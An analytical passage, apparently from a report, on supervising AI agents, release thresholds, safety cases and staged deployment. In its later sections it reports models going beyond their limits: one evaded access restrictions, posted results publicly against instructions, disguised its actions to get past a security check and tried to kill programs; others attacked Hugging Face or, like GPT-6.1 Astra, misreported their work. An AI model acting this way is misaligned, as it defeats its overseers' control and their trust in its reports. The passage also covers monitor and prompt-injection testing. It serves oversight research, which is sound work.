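The automated reviewer is also not reliable enough to replace people. It missed 11% of the planted commands. In the earlier test described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small, so the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

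Despite the evidence that people review poorly, those who know the work do stop some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. An automated reviewer would let some cases of this general kind through. Anthropic wrote that its reviewer could not simply replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises people to check those changes themselves.

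Outside testers have found gaps too. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the reviewer with artificial cases, including attempts to leak data. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

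Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material an agent reads could hijack it. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with the reviewer switched on. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest models without it.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

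Yan ran a comparable test outside the company, though not a replication. In it, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies could explain this: the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts in a session, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave participants good reason to expect trouble. This suggests that reviewers do much better with a few clear requests than with a long series of technical ones,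 but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

A second group in Yan's study got help from a model that allowed safe actions and referred doubtful ones to the person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, yet participants blocked them only 53.9% of the time. An automated reviewer that only flags actions can therefore fail because the person may approve them anyway. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action and makes the agent look for a safer method, though Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

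Yan's third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, clearly less than the participants who decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules evidently did not make them stricter later. The firm should write "never" for anything it is sure about, such as payments to countries where it has no suppliers, because "ask" leaves the decision to a clerk who may already have reviewed hundreds of payments that day.

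Together, these studies support replacing most routine, technical prompts with an automated reviewer that blocks by default. None of them tested a knowledgeable person making a small number of serious decisions, so they give no good reason to remove that person.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor supervision results from how developers build agents and how organisations use them. They say that long use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that people need to supervise it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They see this as Bainbridge's problem in a new setting.

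Part of their argument is that the person using an agent has to get their own work done while also judging the safety of each step, the agent's choice of tools and the possible consequences. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Companies tell users to check for mistakes but seldom give them a practical way to do it, so people fall back on shortcuts. They may treat fluent writing as a sign of accuracy or assume that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

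They also describe a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan without reading it, and the developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training. The model then learns to produce whatever gets quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified, easy-to-skim plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. This can happen whenever developers use approval to measure good work, even if none of them intends it. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to miss.

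Mitchell and colleagues are right to call this loop "potential". Its first part is plausible, because studies show that users prefer agreeable models even though these may encourage misplaced trust. But nobody has yet shown an agent becoming harder to supervise because tired people approved its work. The broader claim also combines two effects that need separate evidence. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence that people lose attention within a session, which a break might restore. The claim that people lose skill over months relies on separate studies of people who use AI at work, and that loss would be much harder to reverse.

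They group their remedies into six kinds. The examples in the table apply each one to the firm's invoices.

| Kind of remedy | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Have the clerk record a decision on a large payment before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choosing what people decide | Let software check totals, and save the clerk's attention for new suppliers and changed bank details |
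| Monitoring the supervision | Watch for reviews that get quicker while approvals stay constant, and plant known errors |
| Training and practice | Make clerks process some invoices without AI, and teach them which errors agents make |
| Workload | Limit the length of review sessions, require breaks and rotate staff |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the work, do not gain from approval and have no quota to meet |

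Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas mostly from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, and they have not tested the whole set on AI agents. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so some remedies will be unpopular. A firm could start with workload and role design, which don't require changes to the software.

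One objection is that people might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The data on coding agents mostly support this reply, because experience has not made developers read approval prompts more carefully. But people may be adapting in another way, by refusing plans and interrupting work that goes in the wrong direction.

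Others think better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also can't fix a quota that rewards fast approval. Finally, some expect well-aligned systems to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could make alignment worse.

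Their hardest disagreement is with Anthropic's practice. They accept automated checks as a supplement for matters that need no judgement, such as whether a total is correct. Anthropic's automated reviewer decides whether the user would have consented to an action, which does require judgement, and it is wrong often enough for their caution to make sense. But in the only direct comparison at this scale, ordinary human judgement did far worse. For routine actions, a firm would do better to accept the automated reviewer and direct its clerks' limited attention elsewhere, as several of the remedies already recommend.

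### Testing supervision with decoys

A deployer can measure how well its supervision works by planting harmless decoy requests and counting how many the reviewers stop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. Some employers already test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake phishing emails.

The firm first collects decoys that resemble errors it fears, such as a duplicate invoice, a supplier's bank details changed by email or a payment ten times the usual size. Each decoy must be harmless even if everybody approves it. The safest method is to change only what the clerk sees, as Anthropic did, and have the software discard the request whatever the clerk decides. The firm should do this without involving the agent, and keep the decoys out of the firm's accounts.

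The firm then places the decoys at random points in the working day, so that some come among the first ten requests and others after the fiftieth. If all the obvious decoys came in the morning and the subtle ones in the afternoon, the catch rate would fall during the day even for clerks who never tired. For each decoy, the firm records whether the clerk stopped it, how many requests came before it and how long the clerk took. It also counts how many genuine requests the clerk wrongly refused, since a clerk who refused everything would catch every decoy.

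If the firm uses an automated reviewer, it should give the reviewer the same decoys. This also partly answers Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails. The firm can then build the same four-way table as for Anthropic's experiment and count the errors each check catches that the other misses.

A handful of decoys is too few to measure reliably how often clerks stop them. If clerks stop 3 out of 20, the measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 38% (at 95% confidence). If they stop 15 out of 100, the range narrows to about 9% to 24%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, the firm needs about 105 decoys early in sessions and another 105 late. Five clerks who each receive one decoy a day would reach that total in about two months. A small firm may have to accept a rougher estimate and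 look only for very bad results.

Using too many decoys can do damage. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In a study she cites, operators with a computer's help did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Frequent decoys would also distort the measurement, since clerks who expect one every hour will look harder than usual. One a day among hundreds of real requests should avoid both problems. The firm should tell clerks that decoys exist, but not when they will appear, and explain each one afterwards so that nobody blames the agent.

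The results also record how individual employees perform. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without supervising any better. A clerk who fears for her job might memorise the style of the decoys or refuse anything unusual. The firm can reduce this risk by reporting results for the whole team, keeping them out of performance reviews and changing the decoys regularly.

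A good score covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so it is little evidence about subtle mistakes in judgement that nobody at the firm would recognise. Last year's real errors make better decoys than invented ones, and an outsider who knows the business may think of others. Oversight also requires being able to stop the agent, so the firm should hold occasional drills in which a clerk has to halt it during a harmless task. If the clerk takes four minutes to find the right button, an agent that sends a payment every ten seconds would send 24 before it stopped.

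Whether a catch rate is too low depends on the harm at stake and the cost of a review. In the earlier example, with a 2% error rate, a cost of $200 per error and a cost of $1 per review, reviewing would lose money if it caught fewer than 25% of errors. The pattern of the results suggests what to change.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good early in a session, poor later | Fatigue | Fewer prompts, shorter sessions, rotation |
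| Poor from the start | Prompts hide the consequences, or reviewers don't know the work | Rewrite the prompts in plain language; train or change the reviewers |
| People catch only what the automated reviewer catches | The checks duplicate each other | Let the automated reviewer handle routine actions; move people to plans and serious decisions |
| Many errors caught, but many valid requests refused | Too little information, or fear of blame | Show the order and payment history; make it easy to phone the supplier |
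| People and the automated reviewer both miss many | No working check | Take away the agent's permission for that action until a check works |

Telling clerks to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long. After changing the arrangement, the firm should run the test again, because a change that looks sensible may achieve nothing, as Yan's participants found with their standing rules. It should also repeat the test whenever it switches models.

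## Judging whether a system is safe enough to release

A firm can test how well its clerks supervise an AI agent, but it can't practically test whether the same model would help a stranger break into a power company. The developer has to judge that before outsiders get the model, and a general capability rating helps little. GPT-6 Astra rates only about Competent overall on the Levels of AGI scale and has the same general intelligence score as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability dangerous enough to delay its release, and put it in a higher risk class than Sol.

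### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers' safety policies use capability thresholds. Each threshold is a defined dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer tests for each ability separately, so a model that is mediocre at accounting can still cross the threshold for hacking.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

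This definition leaves room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. The tests are also better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a browser might have succeeded with better tools or more time. For this reason, the policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include tests meant to draw out everything a model can do. It also makes sense for a developer to act as soon as it can't rule out an ability.

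The three leading developers respond to a threshold in different ways. The entries for Google DeepMind and for Anthropic's board date from 2025.

| Developer | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI research abilities | Stronger safeguards before release; at Critical, further development must also stop until safeguards are in place |
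| Anthropic | Thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, among others | Anthropic argues in regular risk reports that the remaining risk is low; high-risk cases go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | "Alert thresholds" | Internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan |

None of these policies forbids a developer to release a model just because it has crossed a threshold. The developer has to add safeguards and then decide whether they are good enough. It also sets the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for both AI research and weapons since the previous report. Such changes can be improvements, because the company wrote the earlier versions before anyone had seen the abilities in question. But anyone comparing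 two reports has to check whether the thresholds have changed.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

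Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed wider delays. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, was another reason for these delays. The new monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

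OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but this was weak evidence by itself because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

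OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a persistent attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and OpenAI's monitoring of suspicious accounts. The decision therefore depended on how well all these safeguards worked together, and on OpenAI's choice to withhold the strongest hacking abilities from most users at first.

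Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, acknowledges that the company paused some of its work on Astra. But it points out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before its Preparedness Framework contained any safeguards for Critical models, although the company had said it would add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had to work out the safeguards while preparing the launch.

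This is a serious criticism, because a company that writes its standard after finishing a model will be tempted to write one the model can meet. The threshold was still useful because it led OpenAI to delay a valuable product based on preliminary tests, before anybody had used Astra to do harm.

### Building a safety case

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already urged governments to encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases.

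In September, OpenAI published its own guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a large reinforcement learning run, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines do not cover release, but a developer could follow much the same steps for one. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

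Judging whether a system is safe enough to release begins with a claim specific enough to test. For example, a developer might claim that releasing the model to the public, with its filters switched on, will not noticeably increase the number of severe cyberattacks. "This model is safe" is too vague. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones that it can support separately. Anthropic's risk report, for example, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from known misalignment will probably be low.

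The developer next gathers evidence. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence about three kinds of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment training:** staff and automated tools check the training data and repair exercises in which a model can score well by cheating.
- **Containment:** the team isolates the model in several layers, keeps attacking those layers to find holes, and stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
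- **Monitoring:** automated monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have to answer urgent alerts by a deadline.

For a release, the developer would also need evidence about misuse, such as Astra's refusal rate.

All this evidence depends on assumptions, which the developer should write down. It may assume that its testers tried as hard as real attackers will, or that nobody will steal the model and remove its filters. Developers also commonly assume that separate checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous model in five. Together they miss only one in 25 if their failures are unrelated, but still one in five if both miss the same models.

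Anthropic's report concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four arguments, each of which shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion relies on the arguments being reasonably independent, but two of them draw on Anthropic's past experience of training and testing models, so one blind spot could weaken both.

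Someone should then try to find the flaws in the argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague writes a dissenting report with a separate risk assessment, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote because the head of safety can stop a run that everybody else wants. But all the reviewers work for the same company, and a veto does little good if using it would damage the reviewer's career. OpenAI tries to counter this pressure by holding leaders accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

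The last step is to decide in advance what would make the case fail. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. If a discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the argument, the company must carry out a plan to pause all the affected runs. A developer releasing a model could similarly commit to restricting it if outsiders found a reliable way past its filters. Such a rule is easier to agree on before launch, when no customers depend on the model yet.

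### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A safety case depends on its tests, and some recent tests have missed important behaviour. During staff use, OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI ran those tests without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and it took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack.

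OpenAI used the incident to design better tests of whether a model stays within its task. Sol often failed these tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat that failure, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

A model can pass every test and still have rare problems. If it passes 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Before launch, a developer can't easily run enough tests to rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, but millions of customers will soon encounter it many times.

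A developer can simulate deployment to estimate how often each kind of failure will occur after a new model is released. It gives the model tasks like those that people bring to existing models, along with imitation versions of the tools the model would have. After release, the developer compares its estimates with what happens. If it predicted 10 unwanted deletions per 100,000 tasks and monitors found 40, it would have reason to distrust its next forecast. The comparison has to allow for failures that the monitors miss.

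Simulations work best when people use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model attracts new uses, so a simulation based on last month's requests may leave out the week-long projects that people try only after launch. A company's whole computer system is also harder to imitate than a single conversation. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so in real use.

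The same weakness affects the strongest public argument that current models are safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

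If a model is safe only because its capabilities are limited, that safety disappears as models improve, and Anthropic released stronger models in November. A developer that relies on this argument has to make it again for each new model. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

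### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI staff expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

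Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These failings matter most in a model meant to work alone. A clerk who checks the day's payments only by reading an agent's summary would miss an extra payment that the agent made and left out.

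Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical hacking ability. Whether a model crosses a capability threshold is therefore only part of the release decision. A model with a dangerous ability can still be fit for release if it behaves well and its safeguards hold, and a model may be too unreliable to release even if it has no new dangerous ability. The case also suggests that good behaviour does not necessarily carry over from one version to the next, since OpenAI rejected Astra's successor only four weeks after calling Astra its most aligned model to date.

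Encouragingly, a company gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. However, being no worse than the previous model is a relative standard. If the current model behaves badly, a new one can meet that standard and still be unsafe, so the developer also needs an absolute limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions.

### Who checks the developer

At OpenAI, the strongest internal check is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee can halt a release. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

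Not For Private Gain welcomes this but doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. It is also not publicly known whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone had told the committee about the models' earlier escapes.

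Outside assessors are more independent, but the developer usually controls what they see and publish. For a second assessment of Anthropic, METR received extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

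Outside audits are about to become more common. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so a bad audit report would not by itself stop a release.

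California and the EU have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) exposes developers to penalties if they fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of requirements. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

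OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer document is weaker because, for example, it omits the commitment to stop development at Critical and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. If that reading is right, developing Astra without a pause would have broken OpenAI's own policy but not the framework that California can enforce. Companies have a reason to commit to less when the law holds them to their commitments.

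Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

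Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), considers it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He is not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

### Whether the developer should decide

The best reason to let the developer decide is that it knows the most about the system. It has the training records, the model's reasoning and staff who have used the model for weeks. Even METR, which had unusual access, found that much of the evidence about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. A small government office might approve whatever it received or delay everything it did not understand.

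Delaying a release can also do harm. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a brief chance to find and fix security flaws before attackers get equally good tools. If a regulator took six months to approve a model like Astra, hospitals and power companies would wait that long for help fixing their security flaws, while criminals used whatever other tools were available. Developers also sometimes hold back a model without a regulator's order, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra and shelved its successor.

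The case against is that the developer gains from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Competition adds to the pressure to release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate, though it has not settled where the thresholds should be. Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at the company would go further and regulate AI like nuclear power, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each release.

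Developers know their models best, which is a reason for them to run the tests and write the safety case. It is not enough reason to give them the final say, since aircraft makers know their aircraft best and still need a regulator's approval. For most models, outside approval would probably not be worth the burden. For a model that has crossed a threshold like Critical, an outside body should see the unredacted evidence and be able to block the release. OpenAI already asks for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, so the main disagreement is over whether a bad result should be binding.

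Approval at release would still come too late for some of the worst risks. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing, before any decision about releasing them. An outside check on the most dangerous models would therefore have to begin when the developer first gives them tools and a network connection.

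## Widening access in stages and withdrawing it

A developer normally gives a new model tools and a network connection while only a few researchers can use it. Other staff then try it in their ordinary work, followed by selected outsiders and finally anyone who signs up. This order limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. Staff who give it 2,000 tasks a day would see this about once every five days, but customers who give it 10 million would suffer about 1,000 cases on the first day.

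But small groups cannot find every problem. The same staff would need almost 14 years to come across a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks, and they have little reason to try using the model for crime. So at each stage the developer has to add safeguards against problems that the previous, smaller group was unlikely to reveal.

### From research to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI counts special access for vetted security experts and life scientists as a safeguard within external deployment. The table treats selected outside users as a separate stage because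 a developer learns different things from them. It also adds reasons to stop.

| Stage | What the developer learns | Safeguards it adds | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | What the model can do, and whether it tries to leave its test environment | Isolation from the internet; monitoring of all the model's output; a central off switch | An escape that nobody can explain; poor results in tests of alignment or of how easily monitors can follow the model |
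| Staff use | How it behaves in real work with real tools | Filters against misuse; an automated reviewer; monitoring for leaks of company data | New kinds of unwanted action; more alerts than staff can answer |
| Selected outside users | How experts use its most dangerous abilities | Vetting; conditions of use; records of what users do | Misuse by a vetted user; filters that cannot tell attack from defence |
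| General release | Rare failures, and uses that nobody foresaw | Outside tests before launch; investigation of suspicious accounts afterwards | Serious misuse or unexplained failures, which should block any increase in what the model may do alone |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The models have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. OpenAI keeps testing the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break through it.

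The isolation failed in a small way on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of its environment. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Under the current rules, the system stops the work automatically when a monitor detects such a connection, which removes the wait for staff to act.

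OpenAI also has a central control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. A large group of agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. If each acted every five seconds, the group could take up to 70,000 more actions before the output stopped.

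OpenAI regards staff use as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would behave. It applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version. An automated reviewer also sends actions that look risky back to the employee, which Yan's study showed is a weaker safeguard than blocking them outright.

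Safeguards matter in these early stages too, even if a company considers them private. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible.

Before general release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from staff use and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators search for misuse across many accounts. This can reveal an attacker who spreads a project over 20 accounts and sends only harmless-looking requests from each. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and an internal safety group settles disagreements.

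### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

Letting staff use a model can reveal how it behaves, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. OpenAI recounted in July that it had given the model to a limited group of staff and monitored what it did. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.

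Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but the new model often kept trying to get past it. In one task, the user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

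In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve. When a security check blocked the attempt, it disguised its actions to get past the check. It described this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read either would have had a good chance of catching it. A later model that reasoned less visibly might not give such a warning.

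OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so it paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

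OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited staff access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The order of events was sensible, and the pause came while few people had access. The evidence for restoring access was weaker, because a safeguard that staff designed after studying certain incidents ought to do well on replays of them. New tasks would have been a harder test. One of the missed actions was an attempt to shut down every program the model could stop on a machine. It failed only because the command timed out. Rating it as minor makes sense if the aim is to measure damage done, but a deployer deciding whether to widen access should care more about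 what would have happened if the command had worked. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend because it restored only limited access.

### How acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result

A reviewer that looks at one action at a time can miss a problem that exists only in the sequence. Suppose the firm with the invoices lets its agent pay up to $1,000 without approval. The agent has a $9,500 bill to settle, so it makes ten payments of $950. Each is within the limit, but together they pay a bill that the finance director wanted to contest.

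An action can also become harmful because of what came before it. An agent may need to read the payroll file to prepare the accounts, and it may also need to email suppliers about their invoices. If it copies payroll figures into one of those emails, it leaks the staff's salaries. A reviewer who sees only the email may have no way to know where the figures came from. A persistent agent can also use repeated refusals to work out what the reviewer fails to notice.

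A monitor that looks at the whole run can also combine weak evidence. Suppose one run in 1,000 is heading for something the user has forbidden, and a slightly odd kind of action is twice as common in those runs as in ordinary ones. After one such action, the chance that the run is bad is only about 0.2%, so stopping it would almost always be a mistake. Each further action of this kind doubles the odds, if the actions are independent. After ten, the odds have risen from 1:999 to 1,024:999, a chance of about 51%.

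By then the agent has taken ten unusual actions, some of which may be irreversible. Monitoring the whole run is therefore a poor substitute for blocking individual irreversible actions, such as large payments. The firm needs both, and it can supplement the monitor with limits on totals, such as the amount any supplier may receive in a week.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

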